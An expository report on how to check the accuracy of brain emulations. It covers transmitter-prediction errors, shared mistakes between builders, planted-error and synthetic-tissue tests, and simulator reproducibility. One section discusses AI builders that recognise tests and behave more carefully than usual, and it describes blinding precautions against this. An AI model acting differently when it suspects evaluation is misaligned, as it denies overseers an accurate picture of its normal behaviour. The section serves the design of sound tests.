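To simulate a neuron, a builder needs to know whether it excites or inhibits its targets, which depends partly on the transmitter it releases. *Neurotransmitter classification* describes an artificial neural network that identifies transmitters from electron microscope images of a fly brain, which people cannot do reliably. The network takes a cube 640 nanometres wide around each sending site and predicts one of six transmitters. Each neuron is then assigned the transmitter predicted for most of its synapses. The network was trained on cell types whose transmitters other researchers had already identified with molecular methods. On neurons left out of training, it was correct for 87 per cent of synapses and 94 per cent of neurons in the FAFB dataset, and for 78 and 91 per cent in the hemibrain dataset.

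Voting across a neuron's synapses reduces errors much less than it would if the errors were independent. If they were, and each synapse had an 87 per cent chance of being classified correctly, a majority vote of 31 synapses would be wrong for fewer than one neuron in a million. The actual error rate was about 6 per cent, because when a neuron's synapses look unusual, the network tends to misclassify most of them.

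Kenyon cells, in the mushroom body, are the clearest case. They release acetylcholine, but the method labelled them as dopamine neurons in both FlyWire and the hemibrain. Molecular evidence exposed the error. The two maps come from different flies, microscopes and segmentations, yet both had the same wrong label for thousands of cells. Across 2,626 matched cell types, the predictions for the two flies agreed 95 per cent of the time, but that figure includes shared errors like this one. The researchers had left Kenyon cells out of the training data because their synapses look unusual.

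The predicted transmitter was correct for 91 per cent of the 624 FlyWire cell types whose transmitter was known from other work. These appear to include the 356 types from which the researchers drew their training data, so accuracy may be lower for new types. Accuracy was by far the lowest for serotonin, at 33 per cent. The FAFB training data contained only five serotonin neurons.

Other groups have tested predictions with EASI-FISH, which swells the tissue and adds glowing probes that stick to the RNA of chosen genes. A cell that makes acetylcholine, for example, needs the gene *ChAT*. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* describes such tests on neurons that run from the fly's brain to its nerve cord. When the network's prediction had high confidence, the researchers probed for the predicted transmitter and for one other common transmitter as a control. This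 catches wrong predictions efficiently, but it would miss a second transmitter that nobody had probed for.

Some neurons do have a second transmitter. *Cell type-specific driver lines targeting the Drosophila central complex* covers more than 100 cell types in a region involved in navigation. One type, FB4K, has the RNA to release both acetylcholine and glutamate. Another, PFG, appears to use tyramine, which is not among the network's six categories. If so, the network would misclassify PFG, and so would every builder using the same six categories.

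### What an electron microscope scan leaves out

Receptors are the most important omission, because they determine how the receiving cell responds. In the fly, glutamate can excite or inhibit the receiving cell, depending on the receptor. *Neurotransmitter classification* estimates that about 80 per cent of neurons in the central brain have RNA for both an inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one.

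The paper gives an example in which this could change the fly's behavior. The neuron MBON26 makes the fly turn. It connects to a steering neuron both directly and through a third cell, which probably releases glutamate. If glutamate only inhibits in this circuit, activating MBON26 on one side should turn the fly towards that side. If glutamate only excites, or does both as the researchers suspect, the fly should turn away from that side.

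Suppose several builders have to decide whether glutamate excites or inhibits here. Nothing in the scan helps them, so they will rely on published research, and in most published cases from the fly's central brain, glutamate inhibits. They would probably all assume inhibition. Their emulations would then turn the same way, quite possibly the wrong one, and there would be no mismatch to investigate. Builders may interpret weak evidence from a scan differently, but when the scan gives no evidence, they are likely to settle on the same default.

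Electron microscopy has other limits. Gap junctions, which connect cells electrically, show up only at especially high resolution, so most connectomes lack them. Tavakoli and colleagues stained the protein connexin-43 to show some gap junctions between astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, but showing those between neurons would require other stains. Flies also use about 53 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that often accompany a faster transmitter. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* says there is no robust way to detect their effects, but RNA probes can show which cells might release them. *Cell type-specific driver lines* reports that when about half of the region's cell types were tested for 15 neuropeptides, 12 of the 15 turned up in at least one type.

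Mammals are easier in one respect, because experts can often tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by their appearance. A standard scan of a human brain would still not show receptor types or most gap junctions.

### Which checks could be used on a person

Several of the most informative checks require someone to add genes to the animal while it is alive.

| Check | What it requires before death | On a human brain already preserved |
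|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein in selected neurons | Animals bred to make it | Impossible |
| PRISM barcodes | Viruses injected weeks earlier | Impossible |
| LICONN with protein stains | No added genes | Possible only if the preservation suits it |
| RNA probes | No added genes, though the fly studies used bred lines to find the cells | Possible only if the RNA survives |
| Transmitter prediction | Nothing | Possible, with training data from other brains |

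PRISM does not need specially bred animals (Park and colleagues used ordinary mice about a year old), so a living person could in principle receive barcodes. But a single injection labelled only about half the cells in a small region. A person would need viruses to carry foreign genes into most of their 86 billion neurons, which nobody has shown to be possible or safe.

Protein stains are more promising for human brains because they attach to molecules that the brain already contains. If the microscope will mill the tissue away, the decision to use them has to be made before scanning. One option is to scan with a method that swells the tissue and add stains for receptors and gap junctions. PRISM imaged 23 molecular targets in one piece of tissue over 12 rounds. However, each round adds imaging time, and heating the tissue makes some proteins lose the shape that a stain recognises.

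Developers could still use the engineered methods to test builders. They could give several builders a scan of a barcoded mouse brain, withhold the barcodes, and then use them to count how often the builders made the same merge error. This would measure shared errors directly, at least among the labelled neurons. The rate might differ for human brains, because human neurons have longer axons and a human scan would have its own defects.

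## Planted errors and synthetic brains with a known answer

Comparing reconstructions cannot reveal an error that every builder makes. Checking a sample of the places where the reconstructions agree can reveal it, but only if the checkers recognise the error. A test with a known answer can measure both kinds of failure. The organisers can insert deliberate mistakes, called *planted errors*, into a real reconstruction and count how many the checkers find, or they can make a synthetic brain and see whether the builders reconstruct it correctly.

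### Estimating what the checkers missed

The first method, which software engineers call error seeding, is a variant of capture-recapture. Suppose the organisers plant S errors, and the checkers, who don't know which errors are planted, find s of them along with n real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the checkers have found about the same fraction of each, so the total number of real errors is about n × S / s. For example, if they find 900 of 1,000 planted errors and 450 real ones, there were about 450 / 0.9 = 500 real errors, and about 50 remain. Because of chance alone, the true number remaining could be anywhere from about 30 to 70.

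*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains the weakness of planting errors with the example of a lake that contains chub and trout. Tagging some of the chub lets officials estimate how many chub there are, but not how many trout, unless trout are as easy to catch as chub. Similarly, planted errors can be used to estimate the number of real errors only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

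Suppose a reconstruction contains 900 real errors, and the checkers find 90 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones. They will again find 900 planted errors and 450 real ones, so the formula will estimate that 50 real errors remain. In fact 450 remain, and the checkers could not tell this from the counts.

Experiments on software give mixed evidence about how closely planted errors resemble real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 408 programs, each with one planted error, made from 17 programs that people had written separately for the same task. Both planted and real errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, as measured by how long the programs ran before failing, which gives some support for treating them alike. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, so planting the same types of errors as the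 real ones would not be enough to match their difficulty. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a real one.

The bias can also go the other way. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) looked for faults that disturb a program's internal state without affecting its output. Within small units of code, planted faults did this much more often than real ones, which almost always affected the output. Planted faults like these would be harder to find than real ones, so the formula would overestimate how many errors remain.

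For brains, the organisers could reinsert real errors that proofreaders had corrected in an earlier segmentation. These would look more natural than invented errors, but they could still be easier to find than the errors everyone had missed, because proofreaders had already found them.

### Planting in the map and planting in the images

Errors are easy to plant in a finished reconstruction. Software can join two neurons where they touch, cut an axon at a narrow point, add a synapse between two cells that have none, or double the strength of a real synapse. The images stay the same, so a checker who looks at the right place can usually see the error. The doubled strength is an exception, because the images may not show the correct strength.

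To learn about shared errors, the organisers have to plant the same error in every builder's reconstruction. If they planted errors in only one, comparing it with the others would expose nearly all of them and make cross-checking look more effective than it is.

Planted errors scattered through a whole brain also do little to test people who check random samples. If 1,000 of a mouse brain's 100 billion synapses were planted errors, a sample of 300,000 would have about a 1 in 300 chance of including one. It would be better to plant errors in the sample itself. Suppose checkers examine 30,000 places where the builders agree and find no real errors, which suggests an error rate below 1 in 10,000. If they caught only 150 of 200 planted errors mixed in with those places, that limit should rise to about 1 in 7,500.

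The tests above are for the checkers. To test the builders, the organisers have to change the images before the builders receive them. They could imitate the worst gap in FAFB by removing three consecutive images from a clean part of the scan. They would know the right connections because the fibres are easy to follow when the images are present. Suppose 1,000 fibres cross the gap, builder A connects 80 of them wrongly, and builder B connects 70 wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to get the same five or six fibres wrong. If they instead make the same wrong connection for 30, comparing their reconstructions would miss errors in 3 per cent of the fibres at gaps like this one. The figure for real gaps might be higher, because the tissue beside them is often damaged too.

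Removing or blurring information in the images is a fairer test than painting in a convincing synapse. A builder that reports the painted synapse has read the images correctly. When information is missing or blurred, a good builder can use the surrounding tissue or report that it is unsure.

### Artificial errors in connectomics

Connectomics researchers already make artificial errors in large numbers, mostly to train software. In *Morphological Error Detection in 3D Segmentations*, Rolnick, Meirovitch and colleagues (2017) trained a network called MergeNet on merges they made by fusing neighbouring objects in a segmentation. The network's input was only the shape of an object, not the images. Its accuracy on unseen artificial merges ranged from 71 to 92 per cent, depending on the segmentations used for training and testing.

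MergeNet also found real merges, including some in its own training data that nobody had labelled as errors. But the researchers could not measure what share of real merges it found, because too little tissue had expert labels. The 92 per cent therefore applies only to planted merges. MergeNet mistook a glial cell for a merge error because it had learned only the shapes of neurons.

Artificial merges may be easier to find than real ones because two neurons fused at random often make an odd shape. A merge that has survived proofreading is more likely to look like a normal neuron. *An Error Detection and Correction Framework for Connectomics* reported that merges seemed especially easy to detect even among real segmentation errors, and that shape alone was enough to find most errors. False alarms often came from spines that curled back and touched their own branch.

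The scorer in Google's PATHFINDER learned from artificial merges too. In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on such merges, had it produce 126 million more, and used these for 10 per cent of the scorer's examples of implausible shapes. They counted errors against a proofread map of real tissue, which is a much better test than counting artificial errors. The error rate fell from 0.795 to 0.760 per millimetre of axon. They estimate this could save up to 157 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. Larger shares of generated examples worked worse, so the original examples apparently contained something the generated ones lacked.

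Huang and colleagues preferred to train and test Autoproof on real proofreading decisions, because a separately constructed benchmark may not have the same mix of errors. However, real decisions leave out errors that the proofreaders missed, which planted errors can include.

### Synthetic tissue

Researchers can start from the answer and generate images to match it, instead of altering real tissue. In 2024, the Structural Neurobiology Lab at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence released NISB, a set of such images. Software first draws branching "neurons" as random walks, then a generative model produces realistic microscope images around them. The labels contain no human mistakes, and a cube 27 micrometres wide costs less than $200 to make. Each test cube contains about 100 millimetres of neuron.

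The lab tested its own segmentation software on several versions of the tissue. The score measures how far the software follows a neuron before making an error, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Synthetic tissue | Score |
|---|---|
| Thick fibres that never touch | 95.4% |
| Very clear membranes | 33.7% |
| Standard version | 24.4% |
| Some images missing, swapped or distorted | 21.3% |
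| Membranes often invisible | 1.5% |
| Thin fibres that touch | 1.2% |

The same method scored from 1 to 95 per cent depending on how the designers drew the synthetic tissue, so its score there does not show how accurate it would be on a real brain. The lab acknowledges that its simulated cell bodies are too round and that it does not distinguish axons from dendrites. It responds by testing methods in many settings and favouring one that does best in all of them.

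NISB would be well suited to measuring shared errors. Two teams could train builders on it separately and count how often both make the same merge error, without human labelling. The public leaderboard lists only the lab's baseline, so nobody has made this comparison yet.

### The Brain Emulation Challenge

NISB tests only segmentation. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* sets out a test of the whole process, from images to a working model. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, compares the project to ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that let computer vision researchers compare their methods.

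The organisers choose a circuit that performs a known function and use the program Netmorph to simulate how its neurons would grow. They then embed the circuit in artificial tissue, which can include glia and blood vessels. From this they simulate electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, which shows cells' activity as changes in light. Entrants receive these data but not the underlying model. The organisers score each entry on how closely its structure and activity match those of the original circuit, and whether it performs the same function.

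The Challenge is valuable for the redundancy proposal because of its last two scores. The organisers know the strength of every synapse because they chose it, so they could give several builders the same synthetic scan and check whether the builders all make the same wrong inference about a cell's properties. A fair test for a preserved brain would leave out the recordings, which require living tissue.

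The Challenge has no results yet. Carboncopies (2025) described it in its December newsletter as approaching launch, but had not released the first data set by October 2026. Carboncopies' *Challenge Level 1* describes very simple tissue, with a small number of neurons of two easily distinguished types and no glia or blood vessels. Each neuron consists of a cell body and a single axon segment, and any two connected neurons share exactly one synapse. Later levels will be more complex.

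Carboncopies answers the objection about realism by noting that nobody knows exactly how real brains encode information, so builders can't count on correct assumptions when they work on real tissue either. That is a good reason to run the test, since a builder that fails on simple tissue with a known answer is unlikely to succeed on a real brain. Passing would prove much less, because the designers may share the builders' assumptions. If both leave out gap junctions, every builder could get a perfect score and still be wrong about a real brain. The organisers could guard against this by giving the circuit a feature that the simulated microscope doesn't show, then checking whether the builders report that the images leave something undetermined or just guess.

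A simulated scan can certainly expose shared errors, as the tractography challenge showed for fibre bundles.

### The black hole image

Astronomers have already used separate teams and synthetic tests together. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes how the collaboration made the first image of a black hole's shadow. The measurements, from radio telescopes at five sites, were so incomplete that many different images would have fitted them. Any imaging method therefore had to add assumptions, and there was no earlier picture to compare the result with.

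Four teams therefore worked separately for seven weeks, told not to discuss their images or even which data looked unreliable. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used newer methods that search for an image that fits the data and has properties such as smoothness. All four produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south, but the ring's thickness and the pattern of brightness around it varied considerably.

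The teams could still have shared a bias towards rings. In the second stage, the collaboration simulated telescope measurements of four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. It ran three imaging programs with many combinations of settings, 37,500 for one program according to *Coloring Black Holes* (2026), and selected settings that reproduced all the shapes well. Settings that turned the disc or the blobs into a ring would have done badly. With the selected settings, the real data still gave a ring of about the same size.

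Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, argue that this kind of agreement across methods can justify trusting a result when no second instrument exists to repeat the observation. People with only one scan of a destroyed brain would be in a similar position. But the astronomers could trust the ring and set aside the details on which the teams differed, whereas an emulation may depend on such details. The teams also shared one set of measurements, so a fault in the measurements could have misled all of them.

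Teams get harder to keep separate when the exercise is repeated. Five teams working separately also made the first images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) notes that their members already knew from earlier work about problems in the data. Builders that have read each other's published results would be hard to keep separate for the same reason.

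### The secret signal of 2010

LIGO and Virgo, two collaborations that search for gravitational waves, tested their analysts with a planted signal. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues might secretly add fake signals to the data, or none, with the answer kept in a sealed envelope.

On 16 September 2010, a fake signal was planted in the data of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors as a test. It looked like two black holes or neutron stars merging. The analysts, who didn't know it was fake, alerted telescopes, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. An internal committee reviewed the work and voted unanimously that it was ready. The analysts learned in March 2011 that the signal had been planted.

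The analysts had correctly detected a merger, but the type of objects and the sky location they reported didn't match the answer key. The mismatch arose because the team that planted the signal had made it with old software that had two bugs. Organisers who plant errors in a brain map would also need to check their answer key carefully.

According to LIGO slides (2017), the possibility that a signal was fake countered confirmation bias by giving everyone a reason to doubt it. The exercise tested every step from the detectors to the final vote, but one success is too little evidence to estimate how often the analysts would miss a signal. A brain project would need hundreds of planted errors to estimate its miss rate.

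Planting errors also creates a security problem. When LIGO detected a real signal in September 2015, Evans (2015) had to consider whether someone had faked it outside the official procedure, for instance by replacing data files or hacking the control system. Anyone with permission to plant errors in a brain reconstruction could leave some in. The organisers should therefore plant them only in a copy and keep the original where they cannot change it.

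### When the builder recognises the test

LIGO's analysts knew that the signal might be fake but could not tell, so they had to treat it as real. AI builders and checkers might be able to recognise a test. A builder that did so could work more carefully than usual, or avoid alterations that it would make in a real brain. The organisers would then mistake its behaviour under test for its normal behaviour.

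This is a practical concern, because recent AI models sometimes say during a test that they think they are being tested. These remarks make a model's good behaviour harder to interpret, though they do not prove that suspecting a test changes how it behaves.

A checker can also score well by spotting traces of how the test was made. In ConnectomeBench2, each possible merge error comes with a slanted view of the tissue, and the developers used the corrected segmentation to choose its angle. Li and colleagues left that view out because the angle alone could reveal the answer. Planted errors could leave similar traces, such as unusually smooth cuts, recent file dates or slightly different image noise.

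Blinding an AI builder would require several precautions:

- The altered images must have the same noise, file format and processing history as the rest of the scan.
- The builder must not have access to the original images. If the scan is already public, the organisers need unpublished tissue.
- The organisers must withhold the fingerprints of the original images until the test is over, because a fingerprint that doesn't match would show the builder exactly which images they had changed.
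- The people who hold the list of planted errors must not build or check the reconstruction, and no AI system involved in that work should be able to read the list.

The organisers could test the blinding by asking another AI system to sort altered images from untouched ones. If it did better than chance, the builder probably could too. A failure would be less conclusive, because the builder might be more capable than that system.

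Synthetic tissue is much harder to disguise. Any capable builder would notice that the Level 1 tissue has no glia, so a test that uses it measures what a builder can do, but not whether it would do the same with a real person's brain.

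## Running one brain model on different simulators and computers

Two builders could produce identical reconstructions and still deliver emulations that behave differently, because an emulation's behavior also depends on the program and the machine that run it. Checkers therefore need to know how much one model's behavior varies when only the software or hardware changes. Otherwise they may blame a builder for a rounding error, or attribute a real wiring mistake to the computer.

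Older studies of this question used networks with invented wiring. Since 2025, researchers have also moved models based on fly connectomes between machines. Nobody has done this with an emulation of a particular mammal's brain, because none exists.

### How the same equations give different answers

A simulator advances a model in short time steps, often 0.1 milliseconds long. At each step, it adds up the signals reaching each neuron, updates the neuron's voltage, and sends a spike (a brief pulse to other neurons) if the voltage has crossed a threshold.

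Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a simulated neuron might fire if its input exceeds 1,000 units, and receive inputs of 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If a computer that keeps only four digits adds these from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 after each addition, and the neuron doesn't fire. If it adds the two small inputs first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001, and the neuron fires. Ordinary computers keep about 16 digits but have the same problem. They calculate 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, and as 0.6 if they add the last two numbers first.

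Some chips store numbers with fewer bits to save space and power. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons. One widely used neuron model multiplies the square of the voltage by 0.04, which SpiNNaker's standard format stores as about 0.03998. For a neuron at −75 millivolts, this shifts the voltage's calculated rate of change from −10 to −10.12, so the neuron fires slightly late.

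The time step and the integration method, which calculates how the voltage changes during a step, also affect the result. Suppose a voltage of 10 millivolts decays toward zero with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. After one millisecond, the exact value is 9.5123 millivolts. The simplest method, which assumes a constant rate of change during each step, gives 9.5 with a single step and 9.5111 with ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

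The order in which spikes arrive can also change the result. Suppose a neuron's input is 90 and the program caps it at 100. If an excitatory spike worth 20 arrives first, the input rises only to 100, and an inhibitory spike worth −20 then lowers it to 80. In the opposite order, the input falls to 70 and returns to 90. Many models also include random input that stands in for the rest of the brain, so two runs with different random numbers will differ even on the same machine.

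Small differences like these tend to grow in networks of neurons. According to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations*, this often means researchers can compare activity from different simulators only statistically, not spike by spike.

### A patch of cortex on two machines

Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network...*, simulated the cortex under one square millimetre of surface with a model of 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. They ran the model on SpiNNaker and, with the program NEST, on a cluster of ordinary computers. NEST used 64-bit numbers, while SpiNNaker's shorter format made typical excitatory synapses 1 to 2 per cent too weak.

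The researchers simulated ten seconds of activity and discarded the first second. For each of eight groups of neurons, they compared the distributions of firing rates, of how irregularly each neuron fired, and of correlations between pairs of neurons. Changing the simulator and the random numbers together made about as much difference as changing the random numbers alone.

That is good evidence that SpiNNaker can run this kind of model. But the random numbers also set the wiring, so each run had different connections drawn from the same probabilities. The test could show only that groups of neurons behaved alike on average. It would be far too weak for an emulation of one person, because two networks with almost no connections in common could pass it.

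The microcircuit remains a useful benchmark for brain-like hardware, as *Building on models* (2025) describes.

### A published model that was hard to reproduce

In *Reproducing Polychronization* (2018), Pauli, Weidel and colleagues tried to reproduce Eugene Izhikevich's well-known model of 1,000 neurons. Its main result was that the network developed thousands of "polychronous groups", sets of neurons that can fire in a repeatable sequence because of the delays between them. Izhikevich had published the code, and the researchers had long experience with the NEST simulator. They found 4,305 groups when they ran the original program, but only five in ten runs of their own first version.

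The researchers traced the largest differences to the rules for learning. For example, the two versions differed in which pairs of spikes changed a synapse, and in whether they strengthened or weakened it first when two spikes coincided. After the researchers fixed these differences, the programs produced identical spikes for several simulated hours and then diverged. One remaining cause was that the new program calculated 0.04 × v × v + 5 × v, while the original calculated (0.04 × v + 5) × v. The two expressions are algebraically equal but can round differently. Once the researchers matched the order of every such operation, the programs produced identical spikes for all five simulated hours.

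They then ran the exact copy 100 times with different random numbers. In 87 runs, the network settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles per second, and in the other 13 it settled into one of about 40. The original study had analysed a single run and did not mention the slower rhythm. The researchers also wrote a version that followed the same concepts but used more standard arithmetic and its own random numbers. This version had the faster rhythm in only 14 of 100 runs, and they did not find out why.

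If checkers had compared one run of each version, the rhythms would have differed about 77 per cent of the time, so the versions would usually have looked incompatible. But two runs of the exact copy would also have differed 23 per cent of the time. Checkers need many runs of each emulation to tell an unusual run from a real difference between programs.

The exact copy also reproduced the original's numerical faults. Its simulated voltages often reached about 1,000 millivolts, although a neuron was supposed to fire and reset at 30. When Pauli and colleagues shortened the time step from 1 to 0.1 milliseconds and adjusted the synapses to match, the number of groups fell from about 4,300 to 151, while the average firing rate changed only from 3.3 to 2.8 spikes per second. The original's main result was therefore greatly overstated, and an exact match between two programs could not have revealed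 this.

### Choosing what to compare

In *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (2018), Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues worked alongside Trensch and colleagues to compare a version of Izhikevich's program with one on SpiNNaker. They gave both versions the same wiring, synaptic strengths and input, switched off learning, and recorded a minute of activity from each of five saved states.

The comparison exposed a bug that sometimes made eight neurons on SpiNNaker fire 1,000 times a second for several hundred milliseconds. A number had grown too large for its format and wrapped around to a false value. The table shows how the mismatch between the versions changed as the researchers improved the programs. Each figure is the difference between the two versions' averages divided by the typical spread, so zero means equal averages.

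| Stage | Firing rate | Regularity of firing | Correlation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the overflow bug | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After both versions adopted a more accurate method | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| After a correction to SpiNNaker's spike detection | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

(The first row comes from one saved state and the others are averages over five.)

Both firing rates and regularity had to be checked. At the second stage, SpiNNaker's firing rates looked acceptable but its neurons fired much too regularly, and the version with the overflow bug looked acceptable when judged on regularity alone.

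Even at the last stage, the agreement was mostly between averages. Gutzen and colleagues also compared which pairs of neurons tended to fire together, and the match scored only 0.18 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Some of that mismatch may be noise, since each recording lasted just a minute. Still, an emulation of an individual should reproduce which neurons work together as well as how many do.

Both versions used a time step of 1 millisecond. Trensch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them could not show how much error this caused, because it affected both. Simulators, like builders, can have common-mode failures. Pauli and colleagues found the problem by changing the time step, which is a better test than comparing two programs that use the same one.

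### The fly brain on other hardware

In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain, built from the FlyWire connectome and run in the Brian 2 simulator. Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, says it has used such a model to control a simulated fly body.

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes moving the model to twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which have circuits designed for networks of spiking neurons. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, each combining all the synapses from one neuron to another. The researchers first rewrote it for another conventional simulator, STACS. As a test, they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs. On a plot of the Brian 2 rates against the STACS rates, the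 points lay along the line of equality.

The model needed several changes to fit on Loihi 2:

- The chips used whole-number arithmetic in place of floating-point numbers.
- Connection strengths, which had ranged from −2,405 to 1,897, could now range only from −256 to 255. This weakened 1,091 connections, or about 0.007 per cent of them.
- In Brian 2, the artificial input acted directly on the sugar neurons' voltage and forced them to fire. On Loihi 2, it went through the slower variable that normally receives signals from other neurons.

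On Loihi 2, most neurons still fired at similar rates to those in Brian 2, but some fired more, and a cluster of the most active ones fired less. To find out why, Wang and colleagues made the changes one at a time in STACS. Limiting the connection strengths reproduced the higher rates, and changing the input reproduced the lower ones. With both changes, STACS matched Loihi 2. This is a good way to investigate a mismatch because it tests whether the known changes are enough to explain it.

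Wang and colleagues judged agreement from plots and gave no overall figure for it. Only about 0.3 per cent of the neurons were active in the sugar test, so it could have missed many errors in the connections of the rest. Wang and colleagues also tried a time step of 1 millisecond on Loihi 2, which reduced the effect of the changed input. A closer match to the original may therefore come from two approximations that partly cancel each other out.

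In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a model of the male fly's whole nervous system on a single reconfigurable chip. To make the model fit, Ye reduced the stored state of each neuron from 41 bits to 24. Only 42 per cent of spikes then exactly matched those from the 41-bit version, but the correlation in overall activity stayed above 0.99.

Ye also fed the network images of handwritten digits and trained a simple program to identify the digits from its activity. The chosen 24-bit format gave the same answer as the longer one for all 10,000 test images. A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 63 per cent of the spikes and matched only 1 per cent exactly, yet it was slightly more accurate on the digits (87.8 per cent against 86.9). This may be because Ye had tuned the cruder format for accuracy on some training images. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is running the intended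 brain model.

### When exact repetition is possible

Two runs can match bit for bit if they use the same starting state, random numbers, number format and time step, and carry out every operation that involves rounding in the same order. The last condition is difficult to meet on parallel hardware. Ye's chip updates 42 neurons in parallel. Delivering spikes in the order these updates finished would have changed the results, so Ye had the chip deliver them in order of the sending neuron's number. Two ways of storing the spikes then gave identical results on six test inputs. In 2,000 longer tests of the finished chip, the spike counts and digit scores all matched those of a software version.

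Exactness can require more memory, running time and labour. Ye's 41-bit format would have needed 438 memory blocks on a chip that has 340. SpiNNaker normally handles spikes as they arrive and can drop them when it is busy, so van Albada and colleagues had to run it 20 times slower than real time to avoid losing any. Pauli and colleagues say their exact match took a great deal of time, even though both programs were in C++ and they could copy the wiring and random choices from one to the other.

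Making a delivered emulation exactly repeatable may be worthwhile, at least for short test runs. An outside checker could rerun the emulation from a saved state and compare every spike with the builder's record. Any mismatch would mean that the files, the program or the machine had changed. If the builder's hardware gave slightly different results each time, the checker could not tell a small deliberate alteration from ordinary variation.

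### A faithful program can run a wrong model

Trensch and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which checks that a program correctly carries out a model's equations, from *validation*, which checks the model against the real system. They call a comparison between two programs *substantiation*, because it can make both more credible without testing either against a brain.

The fly model gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants and every connection the same 1.8-millisecond delay, and its connections don't change with learning. The Brian 2 and STACS versions both use these assumptions, so their agreement is evidence that the programmers copied the model correctly, but not that a fly's neurons are all alike.

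Checkers could separate the effects of software from the effects of reconstruction by running both builders' emulations on two simulators. Suppose a neuron in builder A's emulation averages 20 spikes per second on one simulator and 21 on the other, while the same neuron in builder B's averages 30 and 31. If these averages remain about the same over many runs, the difference of ten comes from the reconstructions and the difference of one from the simulators. The two simulators should come from separate teams and use different integration methods and time steps, because a fault they shared would affect all four results.

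## Comparing two emulations of one brain whose activity diverges

In many networks of neurons, a tiny difference between two runs grows until their detailed activity no longer matches, which is called *chaotic divergence*. If checkers ran two builders' emulations side by side, they would probably see a neuron fire in one but not the other within a fraction of a second, even if both emulations were excellent. Once the runs have diverged, a mismatched spike gives almost no evidence about whether either builder made a mistake.

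There is no emulated mammal brain to test, so the evidence comes from living tissue, models of generic brains, and climate science, where researchers have the same problem with simulated weather.

### How fast two runs separate

The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average rate at which a very small difference between two runs grows. If the runs start a distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t they are roughly this far apart:

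δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

Differences grow if λ is positive, making the system chaotic, and die away if λ is negative. The formula applies only while the difference is small, because voltages and firing rates have a limited range.

Suppose the difference between two runs grows e-fold (about 2.7 times) every 10 milliseconds and starts at one part in 10¹⁵, about the size of a rounding error. To reach full size, it must grow by a factor of 10¹⁵, or about e^34.5, which takes 34.5 × 10 = 345 milliseconds. Calculating with twice as many digits would only delay this to about 690 milliseconds. Two builders' emulations would start much further apart because their synaptic strengths would differ. A difference of 1 per cent would reach full size in 46 milliseconds.

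Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, tested the effect of one spike in a model with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. They took its long-range wiring from an MRI scan of a human brain, its local circuits from cats, and its neurons' firing patterns from rats. After an hour of simulated time, the network could keep itself active without input or noise. They then ran it twice from the same state, adding one spike to one neuron in the second run. The added spike caused other spikes to appear or disappear, which eventually changed the activity of every neuron. On average, the total electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to move one standard deviation away from the undisturbed run. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference. Larger networks diverged faster.

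Single spikes also have measurable effects in living brains. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. One extra spike in a neuron produced about 28 more in the neurons it connects to, and a detectable rise in firing nearby. They calculated that this amplification makes neurons' voltages vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates, because precise spike times would be too unreliable. If so, two emulations could differ in nearly every spike time and still function the same way.

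Other researchers think single spikes matter more. *Complex events initiated by individual spikes in the human cerebral cortex* reports that one spike in human tissue can set off a series of alternating excitatory and inhibitory signals, far longer than any researchers had detected in other species. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *How single neurons broadcast novelty through brain* (2025), Dietmar Plenz has found that one artificial spike in an awake mouse can trigger widespread responses, which might help the brain notice unexpected events. Izhikevich and Edelman thought their result could support either view. Whichever view is right, a spike-by-spike comparison of long runs won't work, but checkers need to allow for the possibility that a chance difference in spikes will change what an emulation decides to do.

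### Networks that stay in step

Some networks diverge less easily. The American Physical Society's *Every Spike Counts* (2012) describes simulations in which small voltage fluctuations could not change the network's pattern of activity, but a single spike could switch it to a completely different one. In such a network, a rounding error that never added or removed a spike would not cause divergence. Two builders' emulations would still diverge, because different wiring soon produces different spikes.

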